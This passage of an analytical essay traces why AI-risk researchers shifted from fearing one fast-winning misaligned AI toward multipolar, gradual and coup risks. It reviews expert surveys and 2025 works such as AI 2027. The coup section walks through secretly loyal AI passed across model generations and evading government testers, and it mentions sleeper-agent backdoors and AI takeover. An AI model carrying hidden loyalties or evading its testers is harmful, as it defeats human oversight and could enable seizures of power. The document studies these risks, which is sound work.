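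Several ideas in the newer scenarios are older still, and some come from the people most associated with the single-winner story. Kulveit and colleagues trace the idea of a slow catastrophe to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, which described an existential risk in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or its core values. Bostrom called such slow endings "whimpers", as Christiano did in 2019. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared, "a Disneyland with no children". In 2013 he, Stuart Armstrong and Shulman published a model in which competing teams skimp on safety to finish first. In 2016 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote about an "ascended economy", in which automated companies trade with one another and no longer need people. Critch names this idea as a forerunner of his work, along with Alexander's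 2014 essay on systems that nobody can leave even though everyone hates them.

This supports Dai's claim that early writers knew about the other dangers but did less with them. It also counts against the idea that people had to give up fast takeoff to think of these scenarios, because Bostrom wrote about whimpers and races even though he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. Expecting a single winner may still have led him to write less about them, but publication dates can't show why someone left an idea undeveloped.

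### What newcomers brought

Political scientists, philosophers and other newcomers wrote six of the thirteen texts, counting ARCHES. They mostly give reasons other than rejecting a sudden takeoff for turning to many-actor dangers, so the explanation from takeoff speed doesn't seem to fit them well.

Kasirzadeh wanted to connect two kinds of research that had grown apart. Research on existential risk dealt with extinction and permanent collapse, while research on AI ethics dealt with surveillance, discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. She applied systems analysis, the study of how parts of a system affect one another, and noted that people seldom use it to develop scenarios of AI catastrophe.

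In a footnote she suggested two reasons why the fields had separated. The first was that researchers on existential risk historically relied on reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes an action, its environment changes, and it receives a reward. The second was that well-known figures such as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Toby Ord, a philosopher of existential risk, often subscribed to rationalism, effective altruism or longtermism, which some people who work on ethical risks regard as problematic or irrelevant.

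If she is right about the modelling, misalignment came first partly because researchers modelled one agent in an environment, which has little to do with speed. Such a model naturally leads a researcher to ask what the agent wants, and it treats companies, governments and rival AIs as part of the environment, even if progress is slow. Drexler, an insider, made a similar complaint in 2019, tracing the picture of AI as a rational agent to an idealised model of human decision makers. However, someone who thinks takeoff explains the older priorities can answer that a model with one agent seemed adequate because people expected one agent to win. To test which explanation is right, one would have to find early researchers who expected many powerful AIs and still modelled only one. Christiano comes close, since he expected many systems and worked on aligning each of them.

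The number of newcomers may still be growing. Jedlička calls the gradual scenarios a new class and names Krook, and Ishizaki and Sugiyama, who published in 2025, alongside Kasirzadeh and Kulveit. Krook expects people to hand decisions over to AI in a "slow and irrevocable decline" of their autonomy. Ishizaki and Sugiyama model AI that improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity, assuming that only limited resources interfere. Their model has more in common with Yudkowsky's picture than with the production web, although Jedlička classes it with the gradual scenarios. Gradual and many-actor scenarios overlap less than their critics sometimes assume.

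### Do these ideas come from the social sciences?

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch worried that, among researchers concerned with existential risk, those in the humanities and social sciences were doing most of the work on dangers that no single agent causes, and that technical researchers paid these dangers too little attention. If he was right, a researcher's discipline may explain the change better than their beliefs about takeoff, because economists and political scientists study competition between institutions whether AI develops quickly or slowly.

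The table partly supports Critch's remark. People trained in the humanities or social sciences led four of the six entrant texts and none of the seven insider ones. But when Critch wrote in 2021, only one text in the table, the essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, was by social scientists. Christiano trained in computer science, and Critch has a doctorate in mathematics and once worked as an algorithmic trader. The remark fits the texts written after it better than those written before, although Critch was talking about the whole discussion, including governance research that the table leaves out.

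Critch's list of forerunners includes Zwetsloot and Dafoe, but also Yudkowsky, Alexander and the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. Still, Critch used the social sciences to develop his ideas. He thanked Thomas Krendl Gilbert for interdisciplinary feedback, and said he had recently learned that sociologists use the word "field" for a social space whose structure explains how people in it behave. So a technically trained insider could get the idea of a structural cause from other disciplines without changing his mind about takeoff speed.

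Five years later, Jedlička complained that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. had used the social sciences only superficially, borrowing the idea of interacting systems but neglecting theories of social conflict. His complaint suggests that it is easy to exaggerate how much social science influenced these scenarios, at least the most detailed one, whose authors include a physicist and several machine-learning researchers.

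### Ideas that were already there, outside the field

As a reader of Adamczewski's piece suggested, some of the change may have come from people in the field widening its definition to include work that economists or ethicists were doing anyway.

Dafoe was partly a new entrant, and he brought his argument from political science. In 2015, before his first public work on AI existential risk, he published a paper on how far technology determines the course of history. He argued that people may be free to ignore competitive pressure for a while, but that economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale. In 2019, he and Zwetsloot applied much the same idea to AI. He therefore need not have given up an earlier belief in a sudden takeoff.

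In a 2023 television interview, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google to speak about AI's dangers, said his worries were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and that hers were not as "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that smaller harms can add up to a collapse, which would mean that ethical and existential risks can't be separated in this way. If that is right, people who had studied those harms for years were already studying part of an existential risk.

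The definition of existential catastrophe had also helped to exclude gradual scenarios. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord, who in 2020 treated a catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. Under this definition, few gradual catastrophes count as existential, whatever one believes about takeoff.

Kulveit and colleagues moved the boundary of AI safety by citing work that mostly came from outside it. Their related work section covers a 2018 warning by economists that competition from AI might make basic necessities unaffordable, a 2024 study of how competition between states affects how well they treat their people, and an argument that corporations already pursue profit in ways that harm human welfare. Including this work in a paper on existential risk makes the field look as though it has acquired new concerns, when part of the change is that it now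 cites more research from other fields.

Critch had hoped for such crossovers. In 2021 he pointed out that many AI researchers already studied alliances and shared resources among groups of learning systems, but few of them worked on existential risk. His best example of a crossover was a 2020 paper on cooperative AI that Dafoe had written with researchers from DeepMind, including Joel Leibo, who was not on the company's safety team. Leibo later co-wrote Hammond's report on multi-agent risks.

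### What the order of events can show

The dates only partly fit the explanation from takeoff speed. Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* on 24 February 2018, and his *What failure looks like* and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay on structural risk followed about a year later. But Sotala published his list of separate routes to catastrophe twelve days before *Takeoff speeds*. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't discuss takeoff in their essay, so its date alone is no reason to think that Christiano influenced them.

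These writers could easily have influenced one another without leaving a record. Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which published Drexler's report and employed Adamczewski when he wrote about the shift in arguments. Dafoe led the institute's centre for AI governance, and Christiano was a research associate. Under the rule, Dafoe counts as a new entrant in 2019, although he worked at Bostrom's institute. He may have heard the case for a continuous takeoff from colleagues and found structural risks more important as a result, or he may have arrived already interested in structural risks and found that his colleagues had become ready to listen.

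## What surveys say about takeoff beliefs and risk priorities

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 people working on AI safety and governance which catastrophes they thought likely, and whether their views had changed since they joined the field. The second question is useful because publication dates don't show what people believed before they wrote. Some of those surveyed were independent, and the rest worked at organisations such as MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) gives a shortened version of the results, based on 75 replies.

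### Which catastrophes researchers expected

Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the one that happened. In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two more were Christiano's stories about measurable goals and influence-seeking systems. The other two were a war that would not have become a catastrophe without AI, and deliberate misuse. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

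The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%. Respondents disagreed a lot despite the similar medians. Nearly all of them (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three, yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For the Superintelligence scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

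The median respondent put 50% on the three misalignment scenarios together, so misalignment was still the largest single worry. The mean estimates for the five scenarios were all between 15% and 18%, so the Superintelligence scenario made up only about a third of the average probability on misalignment, and Christiano's two stories made up the rest. Most of the worry about misalignment therefore no longer depended on one system suddenly winning.

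The survey measured how likely respondents thought the scenarios were, not where they thought the next researcher should work, so it doesn't show that they still put misalignment first. A commenter tried to infer priorities from the probabilities, and calculated that work on cooperation would be only half as important as work on the hardest version of alignment. Clarke and colleagues doubted that their results could support this sort of conclusion. Better cooperation, for example, could make both war and misalignment less likely, so no field of work corresponds to just one scenario.

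### What the 69% measures

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the Superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. This is the most useful result for the history because it is evidence that people changed their minds, and that the field's average opinion did not shift only because newcomers with other concerns joined.

Non-response can't easily explain this result. If all 75 respondents answered this question, about 52 had lowered their estimate. Even if none of the 60 people who didn't respond had lowered theirs, that would still be 39% of everyone invited.

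But the survey did not ask about takeoff, and the Superintelligence scenario requires one system to pull ahead quickly and to have hostile goals. Someone who came to think alignment was easier than they had feared would lower their estimate, just as someone who stopped expecting a fast takeoff would.

Clarke and colleagues also warned that respondents may have come to think it more likely that something else would happen first, without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible. For example, someone might join the field thinking there is a 6% chance of the Superintelligence scenario and a 4% chance of all other AI catastrophes. If there is a catastrophe, the chance that it is the Superintelligence one is $6/(6+4) = 60\%$. If they later read about production webs and AI-enabled coups and raise the other catastrophes to 14%, that chance falls to $6/(6+14) = 30\%$, although they still give the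 Superintelligence scenario a 6% chance.

This could easily have happened to many people, since almost all the other scenarios became prominent only in the four years or so before Clarke and colleagues published. Someone who joined the field in 2017 after reading Bostrom, and then read Christiano, would have had good reason to lower the share.

Selection may also have played a part. People are more likely to join a field when they find its main argument unusually convincing. Some of them will have overestimated its strength when they joined, and their estimates will tend to fall afterwards even if the field learns nothing new. The survey missed anyone who became sceptical enough to leave, so it could also understate how many people changed their minds.

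Finally, respondents were recalling their past views. Their "first year in the field" could have been 2005 or 2019, so the 69% combines veterans with newcomers. To test whether insiders led the change, we would need separate figures for people who joined before and after about 2015.

### Weak links between the scenarios

If beliefs about takeoff were the main thing dividing researchers, those who expect a fast takeoff would give the Superintelligence scenario a high share, and those who expect a continuous one would favour several of the other scenarios together. In reply to a commenter, Clarke and colleagues reported only weak correlations between some of the scenarios.

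Some correlation would appear even without such a pattern, because the shares have to add up to 100%. If $k$ answers always have the same total and vary equally, the average correlation between two of them is

$$-\frac{1}{k-1},$$

which is $-0.2$ for six answers. Weak negative correlations therefore say little about what people believe.

The lack of a strong pattern is some evidence against the idea that a single belief, such as one about takeoff speed, divided people into camps. The evidence is weak because respondents this unsure of their numbers would give noisy answers, and noise weakens correlations. Clarke and colleagues had also asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, and said the correlations might otherwise have been stronger.

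### Larger surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys with questions on both speed and risk. It has done four since 2016, all of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. Most of these researchers do not work on AI safety, so the surveys can't show why the safety field chose its priorities, but they can show whether people who expect rapid progress worry more about misalignment.

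*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results of the first round. Respondents judged how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

Half of the respondents thought it unlikely. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years. The median chance given for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%.

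AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked participants about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Each participant saw one of three versions of the question. The question is close to one about takeoff speed but not identical, because someone could expect this feedback loop and still think that weaker AI will have transformed the world before it starts.

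*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest round, with answers that AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%. Between the two rounds, researchers' estimate of the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2047 to 2042.

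The changes in the two averages don't establish a connection, because the researchers who came to expect faster progress may not be the ones who became more worried. Expecting powerful AI sooner is also different from expecting a faster takeoff once it arrives.

Participants in the 2024 round also said how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports these shares for "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

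| Scenario | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups gain powerful tools, authoritarian rulers control their populations, or inequality grows | 69–72% each |
| Powerful AI with the wrong goals | 46% |

Misalignment did not come first for these researchers, even though half of them put at least a 10% chance on extinction or something comparable. These answers are compatible, because someone who considers misinformation almost certain and misaligned AI unlikely but far worse has good reason to be concerned about misinformation and to spend more on preventing misalignment.

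AI Impacts has asked its survey participants about both takeoff and risk priorities, but nobody seems to have published a cross-tabulation of the answers. It could compare, for example, how many of those who accept and how many of those who reject the intelligence-explosion argument are very concerned about AI with the wrong goals. Others could produce one from the anonymised answers. A LessWrong post, *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, links to those from the 2023 round, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* links to those from the year before. However, participants in 2022 answered random subsets of the questions, so fewer people answered any particular pair. The question about extinction is the easiest to use, because everyone who finished the survey was asked some version of it, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, but it does not separate misalignment from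 other causes.

The closest published cross-tabulation uses a belief other than takeoff. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses they had collected in summer 2024. They asked people to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most, then sorted the answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, compared with 4.0% for alignment and control, 3.9% for power concentration and 3.4% for existential risk.

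About half of the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Even among those who thought it inevitable, only 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. The difference fits the takeoff explanation, but someone can think that general AI is inevitable and still expect it to arrive slowly over a century.

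O'Donovan and colleagues criticised AI Impacts for treating researchers as experts with privileged knowledge of the future. Their open question avoids this, but it lets each respondent name only one worry, so it probably understates how important existential risk is to them. Many people would say they worry most about their job and still want somebody to work on preventing extinction.

### Beliefs that may matter more than speed

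In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers, to find the beliefs behind disagreements about AI risk. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements, none of which were about takeoff speed.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. In the first, people see AI as a controllable tool. Those who think that future AI will have no goals of its own also tend to think that we can turn it off if it misbehaves and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the second, people see AI as an agent that will develop drives such as self-preservation. If he is right, some people worry about misalignment mainly because they see AI as an agent, and two people could agree about takeoff speed but disagree about whether AI will have goals to align.

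His results also show why a survey has to record people's backgrounds. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, and academics averaged 3.27. Safety researchers also agreed more that existing methods could lead to general AI (3.57 against 2.40). Pooling the two groups would make these beliefs look connected, even if neither predicted the other within each group. The same could happen with beliefs about takeoff speed. However, only about ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme.

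Field also ran a small experiment in which each person read one of four texts. One was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of rapid AI progress in the near future, and another was an ordinary news article that did not mention general AI or extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and there was no clear difference between the texts. This is only weak evidence that a vivid story about fast progress does little to change people's priorities, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. Comparing the final answers of two groups that small would reliably detect only a difference of about a full point or more on the five-point scale.

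Müller and Bostrom (2016) ran one of the earliest surveys on these questions, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked experts how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI and how good or bad the result would be. But respondents rated only the overall outcome, so we can't tell from their answers whether they feared misalignment more than war or dictatorship.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities about intelligence explosions and the risks. Long interviews are better than surveys for finding out why someone holds a view, but a sample of 25 people can reveal only a very strong correlation.

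In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. About a quarter thought AI could already improve itself with little human help, and 30% found it highly plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But most respondents thought the greatest dangers came from how people use AI and from its effects on society. The reported figures don't show whether those who expected self-improvement soon disagreed with the majority.

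*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to measuring priorities. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds and see each other's reasoning between rounds. Of the 272 panel members, 46% counted AI pursuing its own goals among their areas of expertise. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that when panel members chose their top three concerns from 24 risks, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% included power centralisation, while AI pursuing its own goals was not among the top five. But the panel was judging harm by 2030, so someone who expects a decisive takeoff in 2035 could rank misalignment low in that survey and still spend their career on it.

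The Forecasting Research Institute collects numerical predictions from experts and experienced forecasters and later checks them. It would be well placed to compare forecasts of takeoff speed with rankings of particular risks, but its public results don't show that it has done so. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the institute asked in late spring 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population. Like AI Impacts' extinction question, this covers misalignment, war and misuse together. It would also miss a gradual loss of human influence in which few people died.

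The table lists the studies that asked about particular risks and shows how close each comes to relating them to takeoff.

| Study | Respondents | Closest question to takeoff speed | Cross-tabulation with risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | 75 safety and governance researchers | None | Impossible |
| AI Impacts, four rounds | 352 to 2,778 AI researchers | Whether the intelligence-explosion argument is correct | Possible for some rounds, but unpublished |
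| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers | Whether general AI is inevitable | Published |
| Field | 111 AI experts | None | Impossible |
| Cybernews poll | 103 AI researchers | When AI will be able to improve itself | Not reported |

### How many people a survey would need

Suppose that a survey measured how fast a takeoff each person expects and how highly they rank misalignment. If the true correlation between the two is $r$, the number of respondents needed for an 80% chance of detecting it, using the usual 5% significance test, is approximately

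$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the correlation. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in priorities that is associated with differences in takeoff beliefs.

| Correlation | Share of the variation | Respondents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | About 30 |
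| 0.32 | 10% | About 75 |
| 0.2 | 4% | About 194 |
| 0.1 | 1% | About 783 |

A survey with 75 answers, like the one in 2020, would reliably detect only correlations of about 0.32 or more. If takeoff beliefs accounted for a quarter of the variation in priorities, adding two questions to the August 2020 survey would probably have revealed it. Finding no correlation, however, would not have ruled out a modest one.

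The survey needs more people if their answers are noisy. If 60% of the variation in each answer reflects a stable opinion and the rest is noise, a true correlation of 0.5 shows up as about 0.3, and detecting it takes 85 people instead of 30. Noise on this scale is plausible, given how little confidence respondents had in 2020.

Finding out whether takeoff beliefs matter more to insiders than to new entrants is harder still. If the correlation between takeoff beliefs and risk priorities were 0.5 among insiders and 0.2 among entrants, a survey would need about 134 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the 2020 survey's 56% response rate, researchers would have to invite about 480 people, more than three times as many as Clarke and colleagues did.

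AI Impacts' public data could provide a cheaper first test among AI researchers in general. If a quarter of the 2,778 participants in 2023 saw a question on the intelligence explosion, divided equally among its three versions, each version would have about 230 answers, enough to detect a correlation of 0.18 with estimates of extinction risk. If only a random quarter of each group also rated their concern about AI with the wrong goals, about 58 people would remain, and only a correlation of at least 0.36 would be detectable.

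### What to ask

A decisive survey of the safety field would need at least these questions:

1. In what year did you first work on AI risk, what was your training, and which argument persuaded you to start?
2. How likely is it that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one year?
3. How long will it take to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them?
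4. How likely is it that one actor or system will gain a decisive strategic advantage?
5. How likely is it that the most powerful AI will have goals its makers did not intend, if there is one winner and if there are many powers?
6. How would you divide 100 new researchers between misalignment, war, power concentration, gradual disempowerment and other risks?
7. How would you divide them if you were certain that takeoff would be fast, and if you were certain that it would be continuous?
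8. How would you have answered each of these questions in your first year, and which of your answers changed first?

The survey should ask about takeoff in two ways because people's forecasts depend heavily on wording. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2098. Portfolio reports that it is unclear why the gap is so large. The survey should also ask about takeoff speed separately from the chance of a single winner, since the usual explanation combines them.

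Asking people how they would divide the researchers under each kind of takeoff would help most, because it doesn't depend on comparing different people. Suppose that someone would put 80 of the 100 researchers on misalignment if takeoff were certain to be fast, and 60 if it were certain to be continuous. When they were 90% sure of a fast takeoff, they should have chosen about 78. If they are now 30% sure, they should choose

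$$0.3 \times 80 + 0.7 \times 60 = 66.$$

If the respondent chooses 40, takeoff explains 12 of the 38 researchers moved away from misalignment, and something else explains the other 26. This calculation assumes that the respondent divides researchers in proportion to the probabilities and that their two conditional answers have not changed, so the survey should also ask about their first year.

People may misremember their first year, and those who later changed their minds may remember being less certain than they were. Researchers could check the answers of anyone who wrote publicly at the time against their old posts and papers. They should also invite people who have left the field, since a survey of current members can't show whether people changed their minds or the unpersuaded ones left. In future, it would be simpler to survey the same people every two years and see whether their takeoff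 beliefs or their priorities change first.

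## Same expected speed, different priorities

Without a survey of that kind, the next best evidence comes from writers who have stated both their takeoff beliefs and their priorities. Between March and September 2025, several people who thought AI might automate AI research and speed it up enormously published long works on what could follow. They disagreed about what to fear, although they should have mostly agreed if takeoff speed decided priorities.

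Yudkowsky and Soares feared an AI that nobody can control (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar feared people who use obedient AI to seize a country (*AI-enabled coups*, 2025). *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a story with two endings, one for each fear. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set out ten challenges in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Aschenbrenner worried in 2024 about which country would get to superintelligence first (*Situational Awareness*). The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the forecast of fast progress that these writers share, and expected AI to change the world over decades (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025).

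| Work | Expected pace | Can people control the strongest AI? | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Fast | No, with any method now known | The AI itself, whoever builds it |
| Davidson and colleagues | Fast | Quite possibly | A small group that seizes power, about level with AI takeover |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Fast | Yes in one ending, no in the other | Both |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Fast | Possibly | A wide range, including both |
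| Situational Awareness | Fast | Probably | A rival state that wins the race |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradual | Yes, with ordinary engineering | Misuse, inequality and concentrated power |

"Fast" here means that the writers think AI could soon compress years of progress into months. They need not expect a decisive system to arrive while weaker AI has barely changed the world. Davidson, for example, forecasts steep but continuous progress.

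### If nobody can control it

Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling a superintelligence to a very difficult space mission. Adler explains in his review that engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until the spacecraft enters the atmosphere, and that one wrong guess may have destroyed the Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than a hundred million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares think controlling a superintelligence would be harder still, because rocket engineers at least understand their machines precisely.

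If they are right, it makes no difference whether a democracy, a dictator or a careful company builds the system. A person who accepts this has no reason to worry about who will control the winner, and should want everybody to stop. Yudkowsky had already called for a worldwide shutdown in 2023.

Some of their critics also expect fast progress. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a page by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists a critical review by MacAskill and a reply in which Carlsmith asks how human-like an AI's motivations must be for it to be safe. If roughly the right motivations are good enough, developers have much more room for error.

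### How a few people could seize a country

Davidson used to work mainly on takeoff speeds but has more recently turned to the danger of people staging a coup with AI (Filan 2025, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*). He still considered fast takeoff plausible. In March 2025 he and Daniel Eth argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI can do all AI research, better software alone could plausibly make AI progress accelerate, even if nobody built any more computers.

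Coups have always needed many people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to run the ministries, and workers have to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse or warn somebody. Suppose that a plot needs $n$ people and each has a chance $q$ of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 5%, a plot that needs a hundred people stays secret less than 1% of the time, and one that needs five people stays secret 77% of the time. AI workers would not add to the risk in the same way, because developers can give the same loyalty to every copy at once.

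Davidson and colleagues describe how a lead in AI and a loyal AI workforce could work together:

1. AI becomes better than people at AI research. The leading project improves its methods much faster than its rivals, and a small lead becomes a large one.
2. The project's leaders replace their staff with AI systems that answer only to them, so fewer people can notice or object to what they do.
3. The leaders order these systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which passes it on to the one after.
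4. Government testers miss the loyalty because the project's technology is far ahead of theirs.
5. The army buys the systems. When the leaders act, they need only enough force to stop other units from intervening, and in past coups a few battalions have sometimes been enough.

In their illustration, the head of an American government project in 2030 fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology. On the advice of an AI that only he can consult, he makes all future systems secretly loyal to him. Later, when the president tries to escalate a war, the project head surrounds the White House with robots.

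A head of state might not need secrecy, since he could demand that military AI obey him personally and use competition with other countries as the excuse. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes between taking over an existing army, building a private one, and using AI as an elected leader to dismantle checks and balances.

The third step is the most speculative. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until a signal appears, but hiding a goal in one model is much easier than passing it through several generations of models while other people test them. The second and fifth steps could happen without new science if leaders wanted to take them and institutions let them.

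This argument uses the same premise about speed as *Superintelligence*. A lead matters in the first step because growth is fast, and in the fourth because testers with equally advanced AI might find the hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues accept that a fast takeoff could give one actor control. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, they think that actor could well be a person.

### Is a human ruler a tenth as bad?

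In the post that introduced the report, Davidson called AI-enabled coups "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". He has also argued that one person taking over the world might be worse than an AI doing it. He thought that working to prevent a human takeover would be worthwhile even if it were only a tenth as bad, because so few people work on it.

Somebody objected that a successful coup might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race between companies. Let $a$ be the chance that AI would have taken over if the coup had not happened. If a human takeover destroys 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover destroys all of it, stopping the coup changes the expected value of the future by

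$$10\% - a.$$

If $a$ is 30%, stopping the coup makes things worse.

Another participant replied that $a$ is probably much lower in cases where a coup succeeds. The plotters have to trust their AI to seize power, and few people would help them supervise it. If the AI then hands them the power, it was probably obeying them, so alignment was going well. If $a$ is 3%, for example, stopping the coup is worth seven percentage points. The reply is good but incomplete, because a misaligned AI might wait for a few years behind a human dictator who appeared to be in charge.

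The discussion also exposed a conflict between guarding against the people in charge, which favors an AI that can refuse their orders, and guarding against failed alignment, which favors one that always obeys. Because an AI that does whatever its operator says is what a plotter needs, one participant suggested that companies never train such a model and instead give AI values that make it refuse to help with a coup. Another objected that if those values turned out to be wrong, nobody could correct them.

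### One forecast with two endings

In *AI 2027*, a leading American company automates its own research, and its managers and the government have to decide what to do about a system that may be misaligned. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought superintelligence could plausibly arrive by the end of the decade. In an interview with Lawfare, they explained the scenario's two endings. In one, people put the AIs in charge of everything and only then discover that the AIs have their own goals. In the other, engineers fix the misalignment, and an oversight committee of company executives and government officials, including the president, controls the AIs and therefore the world.

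Both endings follow the same rapid takeoff. They differ in whether people took the time to solve alignment, so the scenario is a rough experiment in how the main danger can change while speed stays about the same. Kokotajlo's colleagues include Thomas Larsen, who did safety research at MIRI. Members of the group later gave estimates from 2% to 20% for the chance that a chief executive would use AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself did not take over.

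Their proposals also combine the two worries. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. Spreading power makes a coup harder but also gives more projects the chance to build a misaligned system. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider that a bad trade unless the delay held everywhere.

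### A prize for states

The early authors usually asked what an AI would do with a decisive strategic advantage, but governments can ask what they would do with one. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sorted expert statements into three views. People who hold the *dominance doctrine* expect that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain overwhelming military and economic power and keep control of the machine. People who hold the *extinction doctrine* mostly expect the same pace of progress, but think humanity will lose control. People who hold the *replacement doctrine* expect AI to take over many tasks without overturning the economic or political order.

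In the dominance doctrine, automated research widens the leader's advantage in AI, which the leader then uses to develop weapons. These could include missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to strike back, and huge coordinated swarms of drones. A state with such weapons could force every other country to stop its AI programmes, by threat or by attack.

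Amadori and colleagues add that the winning state might not stay stable. Whoever controls the AI could stage a "snap coup", for example through a back door that one engineer inserted. Davidson and colleagues describe the same danger, and people who hope their country will win the race have good reason to take it seriously.

A doctrine can also cause trouble if it is false. A government that expects the winner to take everything might attack a rival's programme, and a rival that sees AI as ordinary industrial technology would regard the attack as unprovoked. Others prefer not to commit to any doctrine. Clark's *Import AI 473* describes a strategy from the RAND think tank in which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open, because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown.

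The classification has weaknesses. All four authors work at ControlAI or Conjecture, organisations that have campaigned for limits on advanced AI, and they did not count how many experts hold each view. The extinction doctrine covers both a sudden takeover by one system and a gradual handover to many, so it is broader than the classic fear of misalignment. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, appears under more than one heading. He expects dramatic progress and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–25%, but his essay on the benefits of AI leaves much of today's economic and political order in place. Still, he and Yudkowsky could expect the same progress over the next five years and disagree almost completely about what to do.

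### Gradual, and sceptical of both fears

Narayanan and Kapoor reject scenarios in which people suddenly lose control of AI or someone uses it to gain a decisive advantage. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations learning to use those products. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and working practices around it. They also think institutions adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and that they should. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms.

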